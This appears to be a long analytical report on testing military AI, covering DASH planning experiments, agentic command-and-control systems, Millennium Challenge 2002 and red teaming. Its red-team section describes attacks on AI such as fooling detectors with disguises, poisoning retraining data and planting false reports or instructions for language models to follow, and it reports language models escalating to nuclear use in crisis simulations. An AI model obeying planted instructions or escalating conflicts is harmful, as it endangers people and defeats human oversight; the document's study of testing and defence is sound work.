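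The people who knew about the slow reaction could have told the FAA, but they also worked for Boeing, whose aircraft they were checking. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the authorised representatives who responded reported "undue pressure". After the Lion Air crash, a draft FAA review identified gaps in what Boeing had told the agency about MCAS but found no violation of FAA rules. If that is right, stricter enforcement of the same rules would not have alerted the FAA to the slow reaction.

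Hawley writes that the Pentagon leaves most serious evaluation until a system is nearly complete, when program offices have little time or money to change it. Ding similarly argues that accidents become more likely when users first give feedback at the end of development. His four military cases illustrate how late feedback can lead to accidents, but they cannot show how much the risk would fall if users gave feedback earlier.

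Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025), an opinion article, proposes letting specialist testers block the deployment of targeting AI. Its author writes that program managers can now label a known fault an "acceptable risk" and proceed. A veto would give testers power to prevent this, but vetoing Patriot could have left troops without protection. The Defense Science Board judged eight of Patriot's nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

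Giving testers the power to limit how units use a system would often be enough. They could have allowed Patriot to engage ballistic missiles but barred it from firing at suspected anti-radiation missiles until the Army had narrowed the criteria. At Boeing, testers could have required a second sensor before the 737 MAX carried passengers. A named official would also need to answer each finding in writing by a deadline. Otherwise a warning could go unanswered for years, as the analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab did.

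### Testing the operator together with the software

After the Lion Air crash, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that MCAS "and trained pilot are part of the system". Designing an aircraft this way is reasonable, but the pilots must know what they are supposed to correct, and Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals.

Better targeting software can lead to more wrong strikes if its users check its recommendations less. Suppose the software makes 100 errors in 1,000 recommendations and analysts catch 90 percent of the errors, so 10 wrong targets get through. If developers halve the errors to 50, but analysts then trust the software more and catch only 60 percent, 20 wrong targets get through. A test of the software alone would show a large improvement, although the number of wrong strikes could double.

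Testers therefore need to measure how often ordinary users catch errors under the time pressure and competing alarms of war. The tests should also include long periods in which nothing goes wrong. A US general described the Patriot operator's job to Hawley's organisation as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Operators who know that a one-hour test will contain several faults will be far more alert than operators on a routine shift. It would be better to plant a few faults at unannounced times during weeks of routine work on a training system.

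The NTSB recommended that manufacturers consider every alarm that could accompany a fault, and that the FAA develop ways to check assumptions about how pilots respond. Experiments with pilots could also supply the response times needed for simulations like those for ACAS X.

### Trusting software too much or too little

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting tested members of the general public. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made an initial choice, received advice described as coming from a person or an AI system, and could then change their answer.

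Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. This suggests that a brief introduction to a new system could make users too confident. But the experiment compared people who already differed in their knowledge of AI, so it does not establish that training would change a person's trust in the same way. The participants' decisions also put no lives at risk, unlike those of a Patriot crew. An armed force would need to repeat the experiment with its own operators, before and after training.

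Too little trust can also be dangerous. Hawley warns that operators who insist on checking every step could be overwhelmed by a large missile attack. Radiologists in the MASAI trial may also have trusted the AI too little in some of the cases it rated highest-risk.

After the F/A-18 shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval. No more ballistic missiles came during the invasion, so nobody found out whether the new rule would have led to deaths. A test could have measured both risks by mixing false tracks with simulated missile attacks and counting the friendly aircraft that crews shot down and the missiles they let through.

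## AI-generated operational plans: the US Air Force experiments and Agent Network

Testers cannot score operational plans against a known answer, the way they can count a Patriot crew's mistakes when they know which tracks on the screen are false. Several different plans may work, and the plans a commander rejects are never carried out, so their outcomes are unknown. In January 2026 the US Air Force reported that 97 percent of the plans from the best AI tool in an experiment were viable, compared with 48 percent of the plans people wrote. It does not appear to have published who judged the plans or what criteria they used.

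### What testers can check in a plan

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) describes four steps of planning: staff analyse the mission, develop courses of action, compare them through wargames and simulations, and choose one. An expert or a computer can check some parts of the resulting plan, such as whether a bomber has enough fuel to reach its target or whether its tanker will arrive in time. But no calculation can settle whether attacking is better than waiting, or how the enemy will respond. A plan to destroy a bridge can be feasible and still be bad if the commander needs the bridge the next day.

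Developers can score the quality of plans by running them in a combat simulator and awarding points, but someone has to choose the point values. *AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes a US Army prototype that learns to plan attacks by one squad of about 10 soldiers on another. Destroying the enemy squad earns 5 points, plus 0.45 for each enemy killed. Each friendly death subtracts 0.50, and losing the whole squad subtracts another 5. Leaving aside small rewards for movement, an attack that kills all 10 enemies and loses 9 of its own 10 soldiers scores 5 + 4.5 − 4.5 = 5 points. A squad that stays hidden until time runs out, with no losses, scores 0. Few commanders would rank the first outcome higher. The points are meant for training an early prototype, and its simulator leaves out scouting, drones and artillery.

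### The first two DASH experiments

The Air Force instead compared software with people working on the same kinds of problem. Its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) each ran for two weeks at unclassified sites in Las Vegas. Software teams built tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force divides this work into about 50 decisions, and each experiment in 2025 covered one.

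| | DASH 1, April | DASH 2, July | DASH 3, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Decide which actions are possible and permitted | Match weapons to a target | Build a full course of action |
| Software teams | 4 companies, 1 military | 6 companies, 1 military | 6 companies, 1 military |
| Speed | Decisions 7 times faster | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes | Under 1 minute, against 19 minutes |
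| Options | 3 times as many valid ones | 30 times as many | No figure published |
| Quality | Errors on par with people | Errors on par with people | Best tool 97% viable, people 48% |

In DASH 1, American and Canadian battle managers worked through a scenario with their usual tools, then faced similar scenarios with the new software, according to Henley's Air Force release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (2025). The first scenario gave the Air Force a baseline, but it also gave the crews practice. Having half of the crews start with the software would have separated the effect of the software from the effect of practice.

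DASH 2 was an experiment in choosing the best weapon for a given target. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025). The published speed-ups vary widely. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, told reporters that the machines were 16 times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Breaking Defense calculated a factor of 400 in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), using another official's figures of 10 plans in 8 seconds for the software and 3 plans in 16 minutes for people. Ohlund's figure may include the time people took to use the software.

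Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force, the other official, was more cautious about the plans' quality. He told reporters in September 2025 that they "weren't necessarily completely viable". The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quotes his example, in which the software chose a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. He blamed the two-week schedule, which left no time to build in checks, and said people would have to review the software's plans for the foreseeable future.

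His remark is compatible with the official finding that the software's error rate matched that of people. At the same error rate, 30 times as many options include 30 times as many bad ones. If 30 percent are unworkable, a reviewer has to find 3 bad options among 10 proposed by people, but 90 among 300 proposed by software. Checking all 300 at a minute each would take five hours. The tools ranked their options, so staff might look only at the first few. In that case, testers should report how many of the top-ranked options were workable, a figure the Air Force has not published.

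The Air Force also reported that changing one algorithm would have raised one company's tool from about 70 percent valid recommendations to more than 90 percent. Like the fix for the Toronto kidney model, this change would need to be tested on new cases.

### DASH 3 and the 97 percent

American, Canadian and British operators took part in DASH 3. The problems they worked on included planning an air strike, finding new bases for aircraft whose home airfield was damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a drifting Navy ship. The 97 and 48 percent figures come from the Air Force's release, Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026).

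Ohlund explained the low human score in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately put people under pressure and given them work outside their usual training. Most knew air operations, and one enlisted airman with two years' training had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of instructions and data on weapons, and people forgot or misremembered details when they were rushed. The best software retained everything, but its developers had first reformatted the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance for it.

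Memory under pressure is an advantage, since staffs in war also face unfamiliar problems. But the result does not show that the software would outperform an experienced joint staff or do well with raw data. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that generating courses of action was one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

DASH 3 may also have been a weak test of the fault Major General Claude had described. Because of technical limits, the simulation did not fully include weather, and organisers introduced events such as airfield closures by hand. A tool that still ignored the effect of cloud on an infrared sensor could have scored well if none of the test problems depended on that effect. The Air Force reported no "hallucinations", or invented facts, but this does not rule out the fault, because choosing the wrong sensor for the weather is a different kind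 of mistake.

### What the judges' scores support

According to the request for proposals for this task, reposted by BidNet Direct, the Air Force wanted to learn how many decisions the operator and software together would miss, how fast and accurate their decisions would be, and how confident the operator would feel. DVIDS, a military media service, reported that the organisers of an earlier sprint had considered speed, correctness, completeness and user experience. None of these measures defines a viable plan, so a judge might require only that aircraft have enough fuel, or might reject any plan that needlessly endangers a crew.

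The published results also compare software alone with people alone, although the Air Force intends them to work together. If operators correct most of the software's mistakes, the combined score could exceed 97 percent. It could also be lower if they replace the software's good plans with their own.

Reporting only the best of several tools tends to overstate its performance. Suppose all seven tools would produce viable plans 85 percent of the time in the long run, and judges scored 30 plans from each. There would still be about a 29 percent chance that at least one tool scored 97 percent or higher. The Air Force could reduce this problem by publishing all seven scores and testing the winner again on new scenarios.

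Judges should score plans without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote them, and at least two should score each plan. Even their rate of agreement needs care. If two judges each approve 90 percent of plans at random, they will agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

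If these judges agreed on 91 percent of plans, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A low kappa would suggest that the judges had different ideas of what makes a plan viable.

With these precautions, experts could rank tools on the same problems and identify plans that break known limits. Their scores could not establish how often the plans would succeed in war, because the script's writers decide in advance how much the enemy can surprise the planners. Judges with a mistaken belief about the enemy would also reward plans based on that belief.

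### Linked tools in 2026

In May 2026 the Air Force linked tools for all three tasks in an experiment called MASH. Each simulation combined software from different teams, so the output of one tool became the input of the next. Errors can build up along such a chain, as they could between Lavender's names and phones. Testing the tools separately would not show whether a later tool corrected earlier mistakes or made them worse.

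Participants served both as operators and as "expert evaluators", with the developers sitting behind them, according to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. This setup is good for improving software quickly but poor for measuring it, because people may be generous to a tool they helped design. One captain said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for a task a week earlier and could now complete five or six in that time, though he had also had a week of practice. Ohlund said the data analysis was continuing but early trends showed much faster decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

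In September, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) covered a later DASH experiment in which the rules of engagement changed while the scenario was running. Developers and operators could see measurements of each run immediately. The Air Force's account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no viability scores. Ohlund said the experiments were moving towards problems with "no perfect answer", which are more realistic but harder to score.

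### Tests that need no right answer

Testers can find faults in a planning tool without knowing the right answer, as they can when using invented records to test targeting software. They can repeat or reword a question, or rename an airbase, and see whether the advice switches from waiting to attacking. They can also change a detail that should matter, such as adding heavy cloud to a scenario in which the tool recommended an infrared weapon. The tool should then reassess that choice.

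Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so testers need repeated runs to interpret the effect of rewording. Suppose a tool recommends attacking in 60 percent of runs, waiting in 30 percent and withdrawing in 10 percent. Two runs will agree 46 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). If new wording swaps the shares for attacking and withdrawing, two runs with that wording will also agree 46 percent of the time, but a run with the old wording and one with the new will agree only 21 percent of the time. The drop from 46 to 21 percent is the effect of the wording. A tester who ran each version once might miss it or mistake ordinary randomness for it.

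Variety among plans can be useful because the Air Force wants several different options, and 10 feasible routes to a target may be better than one route repeated 10 times. Testers should look for changes in the decisions that matter most, such as whether to attack, and in whether the plans break a known limit. A tool can also pass every consistency test and be wrong each time. If it always ignores cloud, testers will reveal the fault by adding cloud to the scenario, but not by rewording the question.

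### Language models in simulated crises

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had language models play the governments of eight imaginary countries, which could negotiate, arm or attack. All five models they tested escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had models play a fictional US-China crisis that 214 national security experts had also played. The models' choices were broadly similar to the experts' but differed significantly in individual actions. This comparison can reveal unusual behaviour, but it can't show whose choices would have led to better outcomes.

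In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) measured the consistency of five models by letting them answer in their own words and comparing the meanings of the answers. All five were inconsistent, and some recommendations for the same crisis had little or nothing in common. For most of the models, rewording a prompt without changing its meaning could affect the answer more than the usual randomness did. Two officers who word the same question differently could therefore get different advice.

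The models in these studies are now several generations old. Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested newer ones in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the 21 games. GPT-5.2 was mostly restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive in those with a deadline. Testers who ran only open-ended games would have underestimated its aggression, much as Boeing misjudged how pilots would respond when it tested them without the alarms they would hear in flight.

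Park and colleagues take recent crisis simulations as evidence that language models can reason strategically in complex conflicts. They may be right, but playing a crisis well is different from giving good advice in one. A model's performance in a simulation depends partly on the moves and rewards the designer provides, and the model may respond to the scenario as a game rather than as a real crisis. The models in these simulations also made the decisions themselves. To test a decision-support system, researchers would have to give the model's advice to real staff and see which recommendations they accepted.

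### Agent Network

In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which is meant to use AI agents to scan military intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. An agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own sources and tools. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight", but no test results appear to be public.

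Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined whether current methods could support such a promise. They worked mainly from 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, most of them from American, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. They found that these practices relied on eight assumptions about the system under test, in four groups, and concluded that agents weaken all of them.

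| Group | What testers assume | How an agent can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | They can set bounds on its behaviour | It devises new sequences of actions |
| Specifiability | They know its inputs | It chooses which sources to query |
| Specifiability | Its connections are fixed | It gains tools or further agents after approval |
| Stability | It behaves repeatably | Small differences build up over many steps |
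| Stability | Old test results still apply | Its stored memory changes |
| Stability | Its objectives stay the same | It changes priorities with the situation |
| Composability | Tests of the parts hold for the whole | Valid outputs conflict when combined |
| Supervisability | An operator can control it | It works too fast or too opaquely to follow |

The chance of a mistake grows with the number of steps. An agent with a 98 percent chance of getting each step right will complete 20 steps without a mistake only 67 percent of the time, assuming that the errors are independent. In practice, a later step may correct an early mistake or build on it, so testers have to run the whole sequence.

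Combining agents creates a different difficulty, because sound plans can conflict with each other. One illustrative scenario from Richard and colleagues is a planning system with separate agents for supplies, strikes and intelligence collection. The strike agent and the collection agent might each write a plan that needs the same two tanker aircraft. Each plan would pass if tested on its own, but the force could not carry out both.

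### Claims, evidence and argument

Richard and colleagues recommend organising tests as an assurance case, which consists of a claim about what must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence that testers have observed, and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim in real use. For example, the claim might be that a planner almost never sends an aircraft beyond its fuel range, and the evidence might be 3,000 test plans with no violation. The argument would have to include reasons to believe that those plans resemble the ones staff will request in war, and that the planner in use is still the one that the testers examined.

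They consider the argument the weakest part for agents. A program office could complete every required test and record the results correctly, yet have little reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. DASH 3 has a similar gap, although its tools were simpler. The 97 percent figure is evidence, but the Air Force has published no argument that it would hold for other staffs, raw data or an enemy who does not follow the script.

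They think the documented methods cannot support broad claims, such as that an agent is safe for planning, but could support narrower claims as the methods mature. One is that the system works within defined missions and conditions, such as planning refuelling in a particular region. Testers could also claim that the agent reached its recommendation properly, if they examined each source it consulted and each tool it used instead of only the final plan. They could also state how much the recommendations vary between runs.

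The fourth kind concerns fixed rules that other software enforces while the agent is running. A program could block every plan that exceeds an aircraft's range, whatever reasoning produced it. Testers can examine such a rule much more thoroughly than the agent. But a rule can still fail if its data is wrong. A rule against targeting anything on the no-strike list would not have protected the school in Minab if the list was out of date.

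### When memory changes the system

Approval normally applies to the version that testers examined, but the behavior of an agent with memory can change without a software update, because the information it stores affects its later recommendations. For example, if an officer tells a planning agent that a port is closed and the entry stays in its memory after the port reopens, later staff may receive plans that avoid the port without knowing why. A test that starts each run with an empty memory would not reveal this problem.

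Each week, testers could copy the running system, including its memory, and disconnect the copy from live operations. They would give a fixed set of 200 planning problems to this copy and to another with an empty memory, then discard both. If the first copy broke a known limit in 24 plans and the second in 10, chance would rarely explain the gap, and the testers could search the stored memory for the cause. They would need to add new problems occasionally, since developers could otherwise tune the system to the fixed set. The test would detect errors caused by the stored memory, but not a fault that both copies shared.

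Richard and colleagues similarly argue that some evidence can come only from monitoring after fielding, so the decision to field a system has to stay under review. Test results should expire under set conditions, and a named person or office should be responsible for what remains uncertain. A new tool, a new region or a large change in memory could each be a reason to test again. Expiry would have to be automatic, because if commanders could set the conditions aside when they were busy, an expired approval might get the same response as the alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike.

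### How far the analysis reaches

The 2026 analysis is based mainly on documents, plus a dozen interviews with people the researchers knew. They ran no experiments on agents, and most of the literature they used was written before agents were deployed. Their claim that agents undermine current tests is therefore mostly inferred from how agents work. The inference is plausible, but it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a particular system. Classified programs may already use better methods, and informal practice on test ranges seldom appears in public documents. The count of 240 covers practices that someone described and doesn't measure how often or how well testers use them.

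It is also uncertain how closely Agent Network matches the systems described in the paper. The paper presents its design as illustrative, and the public description of Agent Network does not establish how much it remembers or whether it can add tools by itself. An agent that starts afresh for each request and consults a fixed set of databases would avoid several of the problems.

The largest omission is a test of whether operators can supervise the system. Richard and colleagues say that agents weaken the assumption that they can, but leave aside how to test it, because that requires experiments with people and a stable measure of the system's own performance. Agent Network depends on this assumption, since a commander is supposed to choose among its options. Testers could start by planting unworkable plans among the options and counting how many the staff reject at the pace they would face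 in war.

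## Red teams: Millennium Challenge 2002 and the Pentagon's tests of AI

In red teaming, people play the adversary or look for ways a system or plan can fail. Planting bad plans to see whether staff reject them is a simple form of it. The US military's best-known red-team exercise, Millennium Challenge 2002, pitted a US force against a fictional power in the Persian Gulf. The enemy sank much of the US fleet within days, and the organisers then restored the ships and scripted a US victory. The exercise also included an early decision-support system, which gave the staff no warning of the attack.

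### How the fleet was lost

Congress ordered Millennium Challenge 2002, and US Joint Forces Command ran it that July and August. According to *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015), it cost $250 million and involved 13,500 people at 17 simulation sites and nine live training sites. The organisers set it in 2007 and wanted to assess "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information would let US forces win in weeks instead of months.

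One source of that information was the operational net assessment, a database that combined intelligence from several agencies and linked possible US actions to their likely effects. People had compiled it largely by hand, but it had a similar purpose to newer planning tools.

About 350 people played the US side, called Blue, and 90 played the enemy, Red, under the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper. General Buck Kernan, who led Joint Forces Command, promised "free play" and said Red could win.

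Blue sent Red an ultimatum that ended with a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that an invasion was coming and struck first, using explosive speedboats and missiles fired from land, commercial ships and aircraft. In Zenko's account, 19 ships sank within ten minutes, including the aircraft carrier.

Blue had signs of the attack beforehand. Van Riper (2002), in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, writes that Red had rehearsed with about two-thirds of the planned aircraft and seen no reaction from Blue. A Blue intelligence summary had noted training consistent with a nearly simultaneous strike on an important US ship. The Pentagon declassified part of his report only after an 11-year review, according to the National Security Archive (2024).

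Major General Dean Cash, who directed the experiments at Joint Forces Command, could see both sides' moves. In a press briefing, *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), he said the organisers had watched Red prepare the strike while Blue's staff had "absolutely no idea". He said the net assessment, a tool that was supposed to "see all, know all", had obviously failed. He also thought Blue's commander had sensed the danger by talking to other commanders, though the commander still lost his ships.

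### Restoring the ships and restricting Red

Kernan ordered the organisers to refloat the fleet because troops were waiting to rehearse a real landing and the transport aircraft were available for only 36 hours. Restoring the ships was reasonable in itself, since organisers can reset and rerun a simulation, but they also changed the recorded result. A retired naval officer had judged the damage ship by ship, and the control group replaced his findings with a ruling that Blue had lost only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper writes that the group chose the losses so that Blue would have the minimum number of ships it needed to continue.

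The control group also restricted what Red could do:

| What the organisers imposed | Why |
|---|---|
| Red could not start fights at night, though for a time Blue could | Too few staff to run the exercise around the clock |
| Red had to switch on air defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them | The live landing had to start on time |
| Red could not use chemical weapons | Out of character for the enemy commander, and would have delayed the landing |
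| Red forces surrendered on two of four disputed islands | Blue did not have enough forces to take all four |
| Organisers scripted the Red commander's location each day until his planned death | Blue's sensors could not find him in the simulation |

The last two changes gave Blue results its new methods were supposed to achieve. Van Riper stepped down as Red's commander after six days. He concluded that the result was "preordained" from 31 July at the latest, and that the exercise had value only as training.

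Kernan rejected this, saying that Van Riper had judged an experiment as if it were an ordinary exercise and had not known about many of the practical limits. He also gave two reasons to doubt the sinking. The real ships had to stay in permitted training lanes near the shore, and the simulation copied their positions, so the fleet was much closer to Red than the navy would normally allow. The organisers had switched off the ships' simulated defences because they kept attacking civilian traffic.

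These objections are serious, and the attack is weak evidence that Red could have sunk a real fleet. The naval officer checked one fault in the simulation, which had prevented Blue from shooting down missiles launched from aircraft. When he removed every hit by those missiles, Blue's losses fell by only one ship, but his check did not correct for the ships' positions. Cash accepted that the simulation had faults but still asked why the staff had not anticipated the attack.

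Joint Forces Command later acknowledged most of Van Riper's main criticism. In its final report, quoted by Zenko, the command wrote that Red's freedom was "constrained to the point where the end state was scripted". Jones notes in *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* that the command called the loss of the carrier group only "moderately unsuccessful" in the same report.

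The exercise still affected some decisions. According to Zenko, officials told the press that it had validated every major concept. But Kernan said at the September briefing that only two of the four main ones were ready to go forward, and the net assessment was not one of those two. Blue's commander, Lieutenant General B. B. Bell, called the defeat a "eureka" moment and estimates that he later set up at least 20 red teams.

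### A test has to be able to fail

A commander learns nothing about whether a concept works from a guaranteed victory. Suppose the commander thinks the concept has a 50 percent chance of working, and that Blue would win 80 percent of fair exercises if it works and 30 percent if it doesn't. A win should then raise the commander's estimate to 73 percent (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3)), and a loss should lower it to 22 percent. But if the organisers ensure that Blue wins either way, the estimate should stay at 50 percent.

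Joint Forces Command could have kept the live landing and still run a fair test. It could have recorded the sinking as the first result, moved the simulated ships out to sea, repaired their defences and run the attack again. The landing could have gone ahead separately as training. Kernan said he would prefer to test concepts in simulation, where organisers can stop, adjust and repeat. The command would also have had to decide in advance what result would count against the concept.

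Organisers can also spoil a test by assuming that the technology works. In an exercise the year before, the control group told Van Riper that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander never knew where they were. According to Zenko, the group had assumed that future sensors would find them, and Joint Forces Command then told Congress that the exercise supported its concepts. An exercise with targeting software, such as Scarlet Dragon, would have the same flaw if the controllers assumed that every target the software recommended was genuine.

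In another Millennium Challenge incident, Blue made the kind of mistake that often surfaces late in war. It misjudged what was stored at a weapons site and bombed it, and the simulated strike spread a chemical or biological agent among civilians. Kernan called the effects "horrific", and Cash asked why the net assessment had not warned the staff. The organisers had designed the site, so they could recognise the mistake as soon as they worked through the consequences. Yet Van Riper, describing what may be the same strike, writes that the control group ruled it had caused no casualties, which would mean the organisers had the correct answer but recorded a different one.

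### What red teams look for in military AI

The Department of Defense accepts in its 2025 guidebook that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. A red team instead searches for weaknesses as an enemy would.

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, is trying to build a model AI red team through its SABER program. Researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks on AI in laboratories, where they controlled the data and could examine the model. An enemy on a battlefield would have less control, so the operational risks "remain largely unknown", according to DARPA's *SABER*. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month program that is to test ground vehicles and drones repeatedly in realistic conditions.

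A red team's findings depend on how much access it has to the model. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists several levels of access, from "white-box" to "hidden-box". In white-box testing, the team can usually inspect the model, while in black-box testing it sees only the model's inputs and outputs. A successful white-box attack shows that a weakness exists, but an enemy without that access might never find it. If a black-box attack fails, an enemy who has stolen the model might still succeed.

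Many attacks try to deceive sensors. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA project in which engineers spent days training a detection system on Marines walking near it, then challenged eight Marines to reach it unnoticed. All eight succeeded by using simple disguises, such as a cardboard box, or by moving in odd ways. A person would have spotted them easily, but the system had learned to recognise people who walked normally. SABER's red team faces a harder task because the vehicles it targets carry several kinds of sensor.

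An enemy could also corrupt the data used to retrain a model. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) warns that new data could make a model significantly worse, which would be especially serious if nobody noticed. The risk would be greatest for systems that developers retrain in a hurry, as they did with Maven for Ukraine. DARPA plans to include poisoned data in SABER's experiments.

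Language models can be misled through the documents they read. An enemy might plant a false report that the model treats as evidence, or text that it follows as an instruction. SABER excludes language models, and the first edition of the guidebook leaves generative AI testing to later editions. So neither covers this risk for the language models in Maven or for Agent Network, although classified programs may.

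The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office has tested language models in public pilots, but for medical use. In one pilot, announced in January 2025, more than 200 clinicians and health analysts tried three models on tasks such as summarising patients' notes. They reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. Recruiting people who do the work is a good idea for testing targeting tools too, because they know which mistakes would matter and which shortcuts staff take when they are busy.

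A red team can exploit those shortcuts, for instance by sending staff a plausible but wrong recommendation just before a deadline. SABER will measure how attacks affect a human supervisor's decisions as well as the machine. An attack that halves a detector's accuracy may do little harm if the supervisor notices and stops using the detector, while a subtler attack may change which targets are struck.

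### From a finding to a fix

SABER's red team will report its findings to the developers, but improving their systems is outside the program's scope. That separation can keep a red team independent, but someone else then needs the money and authority to make repairs. The National Academies found that nobody below the Air Force's civilian secretary and the military chiefs had the authority to make the department-wide changes that AI testing needed. If nobody is clearly responsible for acting on a finding, it can be neglected, as the exercise warnings about Patriot's identification equipment were.

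Testers should try a repaired detector on new cases, since one retrained on pictures of people under cardboard boxes may still miss a person under a blanket. They should also repeat the ordinary accuracy test in case the repair has made the detector worse at something else.

Other programs may have the same weakness. *Safe and Effective* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends giving testers and contractors common simulation tools, which could include models of how adversaries behave. Secrecy will limit such sharing, since a list of ways to defeat US systems would be valuable to an enemy. Participants in SABER's field events need security clearances, and DARPA must approve anything they publish. No results from the program appear to be public.

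### What a red team's findings prove

One successful attack proves that a fault exists, but not how often it would cause errors in use, because the team chose its cases to cause failures. The eight Marines revealed a serious weakness, but their success does not mean that the system would miss every enemy soldier. To calculate an error rate from the medical pilot's 800 reports, the testers would need to know how many answers the participants examined, how many reports were duplicates and how closely the questions resembled those of real patients.

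A red team's failure to find faults is weak evidence that a system has none. SABER's field events are to last at least seven days each, but a week of testing in dry weather could not reveal a fault that appears only in snow, however skilled the team. A clean report can also result from poor attackers rather than a strong system, so readers need to know what the team tried, how much access it had and whether it has found known faults in other systems.

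Despite these limits, red teaming is useful for errors that surface late, because measurements from real operations may take years or never arrive. Testers who plant a fault get an answer immediately because they know what they changed. If they move a target's coordinates to the house next door, they know the entry is wrong without bombing the house or sending inspectors.

### A trial with planted errors

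Testers could extend the planted-record test suggested for Minab so that it compares the software, the staff and the two together. For example, they could plant errors in 100 entries of a copied list of 2,000 targets. Besides outdated records, the errors could include wrong coordinates and rumours presented as confirmed reports. Some should be hard to spot, and the testers should record how many there are of each type.

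They would first run the software alone. Two teams of ordinary staff would then check the whole list at wartime pace. One would use the software for the first half of the list and the other for the second half, so that each planted error would be checked once with the software and once without it. The results might look like this:

| Who checked the list | Planted errors caught, out of 100 |
|---|---|
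| Software alone | 60 |
| Staff alone | 50 |
| Staff using the software | 65 |

Staff and software together caught 65 percent of the planted errors, more than either caught alone but fewer than they could have. If staff had accepted all 60 correct warnings and caught half of the other 40 errors, as they did without the software, the total would have been 80. If the records show that staff dismissed 10 of the correct warnings and caught only 15 of the 40 errors the software missed, the dismissed warnings would account for 10 of the 15 lost catches, and clearer explanations might recover some of them. The other 5 would suggest automation bias, with staff checking less carefully when the software gave no warning. With only 100 planted errors, though, a difference of 5 could easily be chance, and the 65 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 points.

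The testers should also count the warnings about the other 1,900 entries. Not all would be false alarms, since the original list probably contained mistakes too, so someone should investigate the warnings.

Those discoveries would help estimate how many errors the list already contained, which red teams usually cannot do. If staff using the software caught 65 percent of the planted errors and found 26 real ones, the list probably had about 40 real errors (26 ÷ 0.65), of which 14 remain. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. If real errors are harder to find and staff catch only 40 percent of them, the list had about 65, of which 39 remain.

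The main weakness of such a trial is that testers can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. A red team can look for new kinds, which testers can then plant in larger numbers to measure how often staff and software catch them. Neither the trial nor the red team can rule out a fault that nobody has imagined, so an armed force would still have to inspect a sample of real strike sites.

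Testers should never plant false entries in a live target list, because someone might act on one before the testers could remove it. Before the trial, they should also give a written list of the planted errors and the pass mark to someone outside the command being tested. Otherwise, a commander whose staff missed 35 errors could dismiss 20 of them as unrealistic and report that only 15 got through.

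## US rules on testing before fielding, 2023 to 2026

No published US rule appears to require any particular test, such as a trial with planted errors, for software that only recommends targets. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, calls for realistic testing but largely excludes software that is not part of a weapon. Since May 2025, the Trump administration has cut the office that oversees operational testing, given a new board the power to waive many testing requirements, and set a target of adopting new AI models within 30 days of their release.

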